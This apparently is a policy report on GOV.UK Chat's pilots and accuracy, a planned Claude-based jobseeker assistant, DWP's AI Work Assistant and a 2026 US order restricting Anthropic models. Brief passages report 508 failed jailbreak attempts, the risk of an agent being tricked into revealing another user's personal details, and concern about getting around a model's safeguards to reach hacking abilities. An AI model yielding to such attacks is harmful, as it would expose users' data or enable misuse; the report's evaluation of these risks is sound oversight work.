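| | Website pilot, from November 2024 | App pilot, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 in four weeks |
| Subjects | Business | All GOV.UK guidance |
| Language model | OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at the start | Claude Sonnet 4, through Amazon's Bedrock |
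| Answers GDS reviewed | 1,084 | 1,338 |
| Survey responses | 576 | 45 |

In the website pilot, the Government Digital Service (GDS) also gave 99 people five timed tasks each and asked 15 others to keep a diary for a week. According to GDS's public record of the tool, people found GOV.UK Chat faster and easier than browsing the site, but comparable to the ordinary search box. Its main advantage over search was combining information from several pages in one answer.

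The app pilot was open only to iPhone users who had joined through TestFlight, Apple's system for trying unfinished apps. They were probably more comfortable with new technology than the average jobseeker, and GDS did not report separate results for people looking for work.

### How accurate were the answers?

GOV.UK Chat's accuracy score rose from 76% in the Government Digital Service's (GDS) earliest benchmark to 90% in its latest. Experts and automated tools judged the answers, counting an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. GDS reported that many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question.

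The automated tools measure "factual precision", the share of an answer's statements that are correct, and "factual recall", the share of the necessary facts that it includes. For example, if a married woman asks how to claim Universal Credit, the answer "You can apply for Universal Credit online" has full precision but poor recall, because it omits that her husband has to be part of the claim too.

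This is a strict standard, so 90% accuracy does not mean that one answer in ten was false. But GDS did not publish how many of the inaccurate answers could have cost someone money. It also gave no separate score for benefits, where a jobseeker could lose the most from a wrong answer.

The Open Data Institute, which researches the use of data, tested commercial chatbots on questions about government and found that they were generally accurate but sometimes significantly wrong. GDS said that GOV.UK Chat scored higher than widely used commercial assistants on such questions. That is encouraging, but an assistant with a higher average score could still make occasional serious mistakes.

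It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from Claude. Between the early tests and the app pilot, GDS changed the language model, improved the search for relevant pages, rewrote the instructions and enabled the tool to ask for clarification. GDS credited both its data scientists and better models, but did not estimate how much each contributed. The jobseeker assistant would benefit from a better model automatically, but its developers would have to repeat much of the other work for vacancies and courses.

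GDS also reported that GOV.UK Chat answered 88% of "in-scope" questions, meaning those that GOV.UK guidance covers. The 90% must then refer to the questions it answered, if GDS measured both figures on the same questions, because a tool cannot answer 90% of questions accurately while answering only 88% of them. Multiplying the two gives the share of in-scope questions that got an accurate answer:

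0.88 × 0.90 = 0.792, or about 79%

Out of 1,000 such questions, about 792 would get an accurate answer, 88 would get one that fell short of GDS's standard, and 120 would get none. Unlike people who get no answer, those who get a substandard one may not realise that they need to look elsewhere.

### Satisfaction, speed and attempts at misuse

In the app pilot's survey, 73% of respondents found GOV.UK Chat useful and 64% were satisfied with it. GDS analysed only 45 responses, from 7% of the pilot's users, and people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. Even if the 45 were a random sample, the true share who found it useful could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 84%.

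The figures are also close to those in the 2023 experiment, when nearly 70% of 157 respondents found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. The surveys are too small to rule out a modest improvement, but accuracy apparently rose a good deal without a clear change in satisfaction, perhaps because users often cannot tell whether an answer is complete. DSIT should not treat jobseekers' satisfaction as evidence that the assistant's advice is correct.

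GOV.UK Chat took 10.7 seconds on average to answer. GDS found that users accepted this wait, although they were more satisfied when it simulated faster answers. The newest models were more accurate but slower, and GDS chose accuracy. GDS could show the start of each answer while the model was still writing the rest, but it would first have to redesign the safety checks. An agent that needed five rounds of this length before replying would take nearly a minute.

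GDS counted 508 attempts in the two pilots to "jailbreak" GOV.UK Chat, or trick it into giving an inappropriate or harmful response. All of them failed, although GDS could count only the attempts it recognised. The AI Security Institute and other security testers also found the tool resilient, but warned that nobody could guarantee that every future attempt would fail.

People would have more reason to attack an agent than GOV.UK Chat, because an assistant that stores facts about jobseekers might be tricked into revealing another person's details. Tricking GOV.UK Chat produces an embarrassing screenshot. The 508 failed attempts are not evidence about attacks that seek personal details.

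### What happens to 90% over five steps

Errors add up when an agent works through several steps. Suppose the jobseeker assistant has to do five things correctly for a user:

1. Understand what the person wants.
2. Collect the relevant facts about them.
3. Find the right rule.
4. Apply the rule to those facts.
5. Choose the right service.

If each step goes right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all five go right is:

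0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59, or about 59%

To get the final result right 90% of the time, the assistant would have to get each step right about 98% of the time.

The 59% is an illustration, not a forecast. GDS's 90% is a score for finished answers, which GOV.UK Chat already takes several steps to produce, so each step probably goes right more than 90% of the time. An answer that fails GDS's standard can still lead someone to the right service, and users will correct some mistakes themselves.

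However, applying a rule to someone's circumstances is harder than summarising a page, so an agent could get some steps right less than 90% of the time. Errors may also fall on the same users. If every step failed for the same 10% of users because their circumstances were complicated, the other 90% would get correct help throughout, which is much better than 59%. But the people the assistant failed would probably include many of those who most needed advice.

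### The launch and the first independent tests

The Government Digital Service (GDS) made GOV.UK Chat available in the app on 26 March 2026 without advertising it, and officially launched it on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reported that the app had 563,000 registered users at the time, which means only about 1.4% of them had tried the tool.

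In July, GDS said that "thousands" of people were using GOV.UK Chat and that the app had passed 600,000 downloads. GDS gave no new number of Chat users, so it is hard to know how much the publicity helped. People can use Chat only in the app, after signing in with One Login and agreeing to try it. GDS plans to explore a version for the GOV.UK website.

Early users asked roughly two questions each. That can be enough for GOV.UK Chat, because someone who wants to know how to renew a driving licence has no reason to return. But the jobseeker assistant's memory would be useful only to people who came back. Users most wanted answers about tax, driving and transport, and benefits, so there is little evidence yet of how many people would ask a government chatbot about work.

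In its launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, DSIT cited research suggesting that GOV.UK Chat could answer up to half of callers' questions. DSIT also promised to keep helplines open. The release's sample questions included "How can I find an apprenticeship?", which someone could also ask the jobseeker assistant.

People outside government soon found mistakes. *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (Horton, 2026) describes a report in The Times that the chatbot gave the tax expert Dan Neidle misleading answers, including wrong information about capital gains tax and the income limits for tax-free childcare.

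The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group ran its own tests, with a much smaller sample than GDS's. Its *New GOV.UK chatbot* suggested that accuracy on tax questions was below 90%. In one example, the answer contained the right information but began as if the matter were settled, and only later told the user to check whether their income was over a threshold. Someone who read only the first line could have reached the wrong conclusion.

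Jobseekers could easily make the same mistake. If an answer begins "Yes, you can study while claiming Universal Credit" and mentions the limits on full-time courses four lines later, someone may enrol before reading that far. GDS's assessors could reasonably mark that answer complete, so it would be worth also testing what people believe after reading it.

Ruby Flanagan, a writer for the consumer organisation Which?, asked how to reduce the inheritance tax on her estate. The tool replied that it could not give advice, and rephrasing the question did not help.

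GDS designed GOV.UK Chat not to give advice. A language model checks each finished answer and blocks any that contains it. The jobseeker assistant's main purpose is to give advice, so GDS could not reuse that check unchanged. It would need one that blocks only bad advice, which is much harder to build. Because GOV.UK Chat blocks advice, its scores are very weak evidence of how well Claude would answer a question such as "Should I retrain as an electrician?"

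### From answers to actions

In December 2025, the Government Digital Service wrote that it was exploring how GOV.UK Chat could move from giving answers to performing actions. It wanted to let people complete simple transactions in the chat, an idea inspired by Ukraine's government assistant, Diia.AI. It was also considering how to put the tool inside departments' services and how to pass users to a department's AI agent or customer support staff.

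By March 2026 GDS was working on a way to hand people over to human advisers without making them leave the chat. It called this a longer-term plan and gave no date.

A hand-over would help most when the tool detects that it cannot answer. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, it could help many of the 120 people who got no answer. It would do less for the 88 who got an inaccurate one, because they might see no reason to ask for an adviser and the software might not offer one. GDS could reduce this problem by offering an adviser whenever a question involves a large sum of money or a possible loss of benefits, even if the model's confidence seems high. Departments would have to pay for enough advisers to take those calls.

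AI Studio, a design team in GDS, tries out agents for public services. *Actions, skills and modes*, by Kowalczyk, describes the team's work with the GOV.UK Chat team on an agent that plans, acts and then reviews its work. The designers decide which "actions" the agent can take, such as checking whether someone qualifies for Carer's Allowance. They also write "skills", which guide it through longer processes such as starting a business. The work was done in test environments, not with the public.

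Some of these experiments address weaknesses in simple question-answering tools. Kowalczyk's *'Active listening' for chat interfaces* reviewed 200 real questions and answers from a system connected to GOV.UK. The system tried to answer immediately, so it sometimes misunderstood what people needed or left them without a next step. When asked for the State Pension age, it said it had no specific information and gave a link. The paper's improved version gave the age and offered help with planning for retirement.

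AI Studio has also built a prototype much closer to the jobseeker assistant. Rodger's *Design patterns for AI-guided service journeys* describes an agent that asks young people about their goals and limits, then suggests careers and writes a step-by-step plan. It uses data from the National Careers Service, the King's Trust (a youth charity) and O*NET (an American database of occupations). The team tested it with people aged 16 to 24 and called the first signs very positive, but gave no numbers. Users had also liked Bob Emploi, a French job-search coach, but it did not help them find work.

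Rodger does not mention Anthropic, so it is unclear whether the prototype belongs to the same project as the jobseeker assistant. The teams could share work even if the projects are separate. Kowalczyk says in *Exploring AI as a design material* that GDS was using AI Studio's instructions and guidelines as a starting point for several projects, including GOV.UK Chat.

Neither DSIT nor GDS appears to have published a decision on whether to combine GOV.UK Chat and the jobseeker assistant. DSIT first planned an agentic version of GOV.UK Chat, and in August 2025 the UK government said its employment project "builds on the early success of GOV.UK Chat". But Anthropic called the jobseeker assistant "dedicated" in January 2026, which suggests it is a separate product.

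All these statements would be consistent with an arrangement in which GOV.UK Chat answered general questions and passed people who wanted help finding work to the jobseeker assistant, much as GDS imagined passing users to departments' agents. Users would then not have to choose between two government chatbots. GDS would still have to decide whether to transfer the conversation too, since users would have started it under different privacy terms.

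### Personal details

GDS tells people not to give GOV.UK Chat personal information, and the software checks each message for patterns such as an email address or a 16-digit card number. If it finds one, it rejects the message and tells the user. Another check is meant to block answers that contain personal data.

The filter matches patterns such as phone numbers and email addresses, so it would probably miss a message like "I'm 58, I have arthritis and I've just lost my job in Hull". Under DSIT's terms and conditions, the system processes any personal data that the filter misses. According to the October 2025 privacy notice, clearing the conversation from a phone does not immediately delete it from GDS's servers.

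GDS asks GOV.UK Chat users to leave out the details that the jobseeker assistant was meant to remember, so the pilots could not show whether Claude would record those details correctly, detect when they were out of date or use them only where they mattered. The pilots also did not test advice based on a person's records, because GOV.UK Chat cannot access information that people have given to other government services.

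GOV.UK Chat has a limited form of memory, as it keeps a conversation history and uses earlier messages to interpret new questions. But the UK government's guidance advises people to clear their chats before asking about something new, because this will "make your answers more accurate". If a few old messages about childcare can make an answer about driving licences worse, months of stored facts could cause similar problems for a jobseeker. GDS could measure the effect by asking the assistant the same questions with its memory on and off, and having experts compare the answers.

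## June to December 2026: the pilot, other job tools and reliance on a US supplier

By early December 2026, neither GDS nor Anthropic appeared to have announced that jobseekers could use the assistant or published any test results. The only official sign that testing had started came in March, when Murray told Parliament that GDS was carrying out the pilot and would finish it soon.

Murray's answer is hard to reconcile with the January press release, in which DSIT expected a pilot later in the year. Officials may have used "pilot" in two senses. In the 2025 tender, it meant the whole 12-month contract, including building a prototype. Most readers of the January announcement would have taken it to mean a trial with real jobseekers. The answer could therefore be accurate even if nobody outside government had used the assistant.

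The Government Digital Service (GDS) could also have tested the jobseeker assistant with a small invited group without announcing the test. But GDS wrote at length about its two pilots of GOV.UK Chat, and it has published nothing similar about this assistant.

Other omissions are weaker evidence. In early December the Government Digital Service featured six items on its GOV.UK page, including passkeys and a digital card for veterans. The jobseeker assistant was not among them, but such a short list leaves out most of an organisation's work. In UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), a written answer from 16 November, Western listed government action on AI and jobs, such as £23 million for a new AI Economics Institute. Western did not mention the assistant, but also left out an AI tool for jobseekers that DWP itself had launched in June.

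If the contract followed the terms of the tender, it ended on 1 October 2026 unless the government extended it to 1 April 2027. The target set in August 2025 was a national rollout from the end of 2027. If a public pilot opened in January 2027 and GDS followed its users for ten months, as researchers did in the Manchester trial of job suggestions, GDS would have its first employment results in November 2027. That would leave almost no time to act on them before the earliest rollout date.

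### GDS moves to another department

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT, which had announced the assistant, dividing its work among other ministries. According to *Machinery of Government changes*, a government fact sheet, GDS moved to an expanded Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which also took over policy on digital identity. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, took over the AI Security Institute, AI strategy and the work of getting public bodies to adopt AI.

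GDS's leadership changed less than its parent department did. Markson (2026), in *DCMS perm sec Susannah Storey becomes head of digital and data profession*, named Christine Bellamy and Emily Middleton as the leaders of GDS. Both had held senior digital posts before the move, and Bellamy had been director of GOV.UK. GDS said its mission had not changed.

The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, was more concerned. It argued that DSIT had only just recovered from taking on digital government in 2024, and that moving responsibilities again would cause uncertainty and a loss of focus.

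The main difficulty for the jobseeker assistant is that no department now controls both GDS and policy on AI in public services, as DSIT used to. DCMS runs the team that would build the assistant, the Cabinet Office leads on AI adoption, and DWP runs most of the services the assistant would send people to. The government has not said which department would decide whether the assistant is launched nationally. DCMS has probably also replaced DSIT as the data controller, which a future privacy notice would need to make clear.

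### DWP's AI Work Assistant

While the jobseeker assistant was not yet publicly visible, DWP put a similar tool online. On 8 June, Starmer (2026) announced an "AI jobs tool" in *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026*, saying it would help people out of work find suitable jobs and create CVs. This was the AI Work Assistant. DWP planned a three-month trial of the tool, which would offer advice on careers and job applications at any hour, according to The Star's *Starmer to roll out UK job centre tools to beat AI*. The Independent's *Starmer to unveil artificial intelligence plan to help jobseekers find work* (2026) added that the trial would be online and the tool included a CV builder.

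DWP seems to have built much of the AI Work Assistant itself. On 2 July it published *Get Britain Working* (2026), a progress report on its employment reforms. The Career Development Institute, the professional body for careers advisers, summarised the report in *DWP update on the Jobs and Careers Service*. According to the summary, DWP had brought its digital platform in-house and launched three tools: an "AI conversational tool" that helps identify what a person needs, an action plan tool and a CV builder. The conversational tool is very likely the AI Work Assistant, since it appeared at the same time and alongside the same CV builder. DWP does not appear to have named the company that supplies the language model, so the model could be Claude or a competitor's.

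The tools are on DWP's Work Hub site. Its designers described their research in *How user-centred design shaped a new jobs and careers homepage* (2026). They sorted jobseekers by how confident they were of finding work and how much they were doing to find it, which gave four groups:

| | Doing very little | Doing all they can |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident of finding work** | Hopeful but passive | Resilient and ready |
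| **Not confident** | Stuck and overwhelmed | Discouraged but trying |

The designers then tested two homepages. One listed the tools, and the other showed a statement for each group, such as "I've applied for so many jobs and I'm not getting anywhere", with a link to the most suitable tool. They reported that the second version did much better, but gave no figures.

This is a simple way to offer different help to the pessimistic jobseekers whom Crépon and colleagues identified. A person who clicks on the statement about fruitless applications tells the site something that a chatbot might need several questions to find out. But this relies on people judging themselves correctly. Someone who sends out 50 careless applications may choose the same statement as someone who sends out 50 good ones in a town with few vacancies.

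If the trial began on the day of the announcement, it should have ended in early September. DWP does not appear to have published any results by December. DWP could measure the tool's effect on employment more easily than GDS could, because it can see from employers' payroll reports what people on Universal Credit earn each month. It could compare the earnings of claimants invited to use the tool with those of similar claimants who were not.

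GDS would benefit from seeing such results before launching its own assistant, but may not hear about them promptly. In October, the National Audit Office report *DWP's approach to innovation* found that the department was running valuable experiments, with some signs of better service and productivity. It also found that DWP had more to do to share what it learned internally; sharing it with another ministry is usually harder.

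### Would people still get a human adviser?

Starmer's office promoted the tool as a "job centre in your pocket", which raised the question of what would happen to human advisers. HRreview's *‘Job centre in your pocket’ plan raises questions over role of AI* reported that Lizzie Crowley, skills adviser at the CIPD, the human resources body, welcomed the plan but said AI should "enhance, not replace" the human insight and trust behind good employment support. She thought face-to-face help remained essential for people furthest from work, and that employers would need confidence in how a tool matched candidates to jobs.

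The government does not appear to have replied to the CIPD directly. In its March blog post on the new employment service, the government had asked work coaches what would free up more time for "the conversations that count", which suggests it wanted technology to take over routine work and leave the advice to people. Western also pointed to human work coaches in a September answer to the UK Parliament about AI and job losses.

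DWP's detailed plans are less generous. The CDI described the new service as digital first, with human help where needed. It said qualified careers advisers would concentrate on people who face greater barriers to work or learning, whether or not they claim benefits. While DWP was still planning the service, it said people not on benefits would be "served digitally, through a self-service option", according to FE Week's *Careers advisers promised DWP transition plan within six months*.

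A 50-year-old office manager with savings, a redundancy payment, no disability and no benefit claim might fall outside both groups. But if the local insurance company that employed them has closed, they may need a long conversation about what to do next. For them, an AI tool could replace the adviser even if DWP did not intend it to. The CIPD's principle is easy to agree with, but it needs a rule about who can ask for a human adviser and how quickly they will get one.

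### The new Jobs and Careers Service

DWP launched at least part of its combined Jobs and Careers Service in England on schedule. *Hundreds of outsourced careers staff move in-house to DWP* (Mellor, 2026) reported that about 500 careers advisers and 300 office staff joined the department on 1 October 2026, as the National Careers Service's contracts with outside organisations ended. More than 50 organisations had delivered the advice since 2012, at a cost of up to £55 million a year. Adults now get it through Jobcentres or by phone.

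DWP told Mellor that it planned to keep helping about 300,000 people a year and that "everyone" who wanted careers advice could get it, which sounds more open than the earlier plan for self-service. Each of the 500 advisers would see 600 people a year on average, or about 13 new people a week if they work 46 weeks. Advisers can manage that with one appointment per person, but they would struggle to give many people continuing support. DWP will therefore probably have to rely on digital tools for much of the support.

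The rest of the service is unfinished. In UK Parliament's *Jobcentres* (2026), a written answer from 26 October, Western said the government aimed to deliver as much of the reform as possible by the end of this Parliament, but that the timing would depend on what DWP learned from its trials. Western also said the government could not yet give an approved budget.

The change in October also shows why a careers assistant needs constant maintenance. The National Careers Service renamed its website "Get careers information and advice" and stopped offering webchat, email and call-backs. Its web address stayed the same and old links still worked. A check for broken links would therefore have missed the change, and an assistant could have kept directing people to a webchat that no longer existed.

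The assistant's memory would add to the problem. Claire, the invented user in Derby, was sent to the National Careers Service in June. If the assistant had saved "contact a National Careers Service adviser by webchat" as her next step, it would have had to replace that in October with a phone number or a Jobcentre appointment. GDS would need software to find every saved plan affected by a change like this. It would also need advance warning from DWP, which should be possible for a merger that ministers had planned for over a year.

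### Local schemes in Barnsley and Liverpool

The government has also started smaller schemes that use AI to help people into work. On 25 August, *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training to help them find work* announced two in Barnsley, which the government named the UK's first "Tech Town". The first, Getting Job Ready with AI, was due to begin in September. Jobcentres refer people to the course, which teaches them to use AI to search for roles, adapt CVs and cover letters, and practise for interviews.

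The course teaches jobseekers to use existing tools rather than giving them a new government assistant. It is for people already comfortable with everyday technology, so it leaves out many who would find an AI assistant hardest to use. The cover letter training may help less than the organisers hope, because *Labor market signals* found in experiments that AI improved letters without producing more interviews. Interview practice seems a better use of the time, since candidates still have to answer the questions themselves.

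The second scheme, AI Career Launchpad, is a partnership with Barnsley College worth more than £400,000. It offers six months of training linked to a Level 4 apprenticeship, which is roughly equivalent to the first year of university. Placements at local employers give trainees work experience and a wage, which an online assistant cannot provide. The first group is due to start in early 2027.

The Liverpool scheme is closer to the jobseeker assistant. On 20 November the Cabinet Office announced a 12-month partnership between the Liverpool City Region and the Incubator for AI, a team of government engineers. From January 2027 the engineers will work inside the Combined Authority and its six councils on tools for people aged 16 to 24 who are out of work and education, or at risk of it. Some tools are for the young people and others are for their advisers. The partners will also explore combining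 records from different public services so that advisers can spot sooner who needs help.

Combining young people's records could help advisers reach those who would never open an assistant on GOV.UK. If a college recorded that a 17-year-old had stopped attending, an adviser could phone her before she had been out of education for a year. But she would not have asked for help, and might not know that anyone had combined her records. The jobseeker assistant would have only the information users chose to give it, unless GDS connected it to other records, so it would intrude less on privacy but would not reach people who don't ask for help.

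### How much the tools overlap

| | Jobseeker assistant | DWP's AI Work Assistant and Work Hub | Getting Job Ready with AI, Barnsley | Liverpool tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For whom | People entering or re-entering work | Anyone looking for work or a better job | Jobseekers already comfortable with technology | People aged 16 to 24, and their advisers |
| Career advice | Yes | Yes | Not the main aim | Yes |
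| Finding vacancies | Help promised, search not specified | Yes | Teaches people to search with AI | Help promised, search not specified |
| CVs | Not mentioned | Yes | Teaches people to adapt them with AI | Not mentioned |
| Explaining benefits and other support | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Memory between visits | Yes | Not specified | Not applicable | Not specified |
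| State in early December 2026 | No public launch announced | Online; no trial results published | Due to start in September; no results published | Work starts in January 2027 |

The AI Work Assistant duplicates both services DSIT promised jobseekers in January, career advice and help finding a job. DWP also has stronger resources for both. It runs Find a Job, employs the careers advisers and now has a CV builder. GDS would need DWP's agreement to connect the jobseeker assistant to any of them.

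GDS almost certainly knew about this, because its GOV.UK team worked with DWP on Work Hub's branding and illustrations. The two projects may have started separately, with DSIT looking for a first use for AI agents and DWP rebuilding its employment service. Someone in England who loses their job could eventually be able to get help from GOV.UK Chat, the jobseeker assistant and the AI Work Assistant, each with different information about that person.

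The case for a separate jobseeker assistant is strongest where a question involves several departments. Suppose a payroll office offers Claire 20 hours a week and she asks whether she would be better off taking the job. The answer depends on her husband's wages, income tax, any Universal Credit, the cost of after-school care and whether the family gets help with council tax. A DWP tool that helps with CVs and applications does not cover most of this. An assistant from GDS could work through it and then send Claire to Work Hub if she decided to look for a better job.

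People on benefits might also speak more freely to an assistant outside DWP if GDS promised not to pass on what they said. If GDS could deliver neither advantage, improving DWP's tool would be better than launching a second one.

### The US order of June 2026

A few days after Starmer announced the AI Work Assistant, a US government order showed how quickly a British service could lose an American model. The order required Anthropic, on national security grounds, to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Trump ban on AI access to foreign users forces Anthropic to suspend* (Alencar, 2026) reported on 13 June that Anthropic had responded by suspending both models for all users, including Americans.

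US officials worried that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and unlock the stronger hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic complied but disagreed. It said the vulnerability was narrow, no tester had found a general way around the safeguards, and the same standard would stop other companies releasing advanced models too.

Starmer's government asked for an exemption for Britain. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reported that a source had told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. Anthropic executives met US officials on 15 June but did not get the restrictions lifted, so the restrictions lasted at least three days and probably longer. Jones (2026) wrote on 9 September, in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, that the US had since restored access, but did not say when it had done so or how the dispute ended.

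None of these reports named a British public service that lost access. GOV.UK Chat had been running on Claude Sonnet 4, a much older model, and the order covered only the two newest. GDS still faced some risk that week, because Anthropic was withdrawing Sonnet 4 from its own service just as the newest models became unavailable. A team that had chosen Fable 5 as the replacement would have had to choose again within days. GDS probably avoided this because it tests models at length before using them, and Amazon may have kept Sonnet 4 available for longer.

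The episode is a reason for the jobseeker assistant to use a well-tested older model even when a better one is available. Running Claude in Ireland, as GDS does, would not have exempted British users, because the order was based on users' nationality. The 2025 memorandum would not have helped, because Anthropic did not want the restriction either.

GDS can switch models, but Anthropic's customers had almost no warning, so GDS would need to have a second model already connected and tested to keep the assistant running. A model from another American company would protect the assistant against an order aimed at Anthropic, like this one. To guard against a wider ban, GDS would need a model it could download and run on computers in Britain. Such a model might be worse at complicated questions about benefits, but GDS could still use it to find out where someone lives and send them to the right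 service.

If Claude stopped working, ordinary software could still display the assistant's saved facts, plans and links, which would be in the government's own database. This is the cheapest precaution and needs no second model. Claire could not ask a new question, but she could see which course she had chosen and find the phone number for a careers adviser.

The harm from a sudden loss of access also depends on what other help is available. Losing an optional assistant for a week is a nuisance if people can still phone an adviser or visit a Jobcentre. It would be more serious if DWP had cut those services because the assistant was handling most enquiries. Ministers should therefore include the cost of keeping human help available in the assistant's budget, rather than plan to save money by cutting that help once the assistant works.

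### Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without a British test

In early September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first submitting it to the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Jones, this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. The institute did test OpenAI's new Astra model, which came out the same week.

Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and that it was working with the US government to give more American and international partners access as quickly as possible. This does not directly explain why the institute could not test the model. US restrictions may have prevented Anthropic from sharing it, but the company did not say so in the statement Jones quoted. The Cabinet Office, by then responsible for the institute, said only that the institute continued to work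 closely with companies including Anthropic.

In January Anthropic had described the GOV.UK project under a heading about putting safety first. It presented the project as building on the 2025 memorandum, in which it had agreed to continue research with the institute. In June it said it had developed Fable 5's safeguards after working with both the US government and the institute, so that work had continued for at least some models. The memorandum does not promise the institute access to every model, so releasing Mythos 5.1 untested did not break it. But the release shows that Anthropic can stop cooperating with the institute on a particular model, and that the British government has no way to make it continue.

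Jobseekers faced no direct risk from this. GDS would have no reason to use a specialist cybersecurity model for career advice, and the institute's tests for dangerous abilities would not show whether a model gave the correct savings limit for Universal Credit. The concern is later versions of Claude that GDS might want to use. The institute helped to test GOV.UK Chat, and its staff can do such work better if they already know the underlying model's weaknesses.

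GDS could deal with this in its contract by agreeing to move the jobseeker assistant only to versions of Claude that the institute has examined. It might then have to wait longer for a better model, but it already has good reasons to avoid the newest ones.
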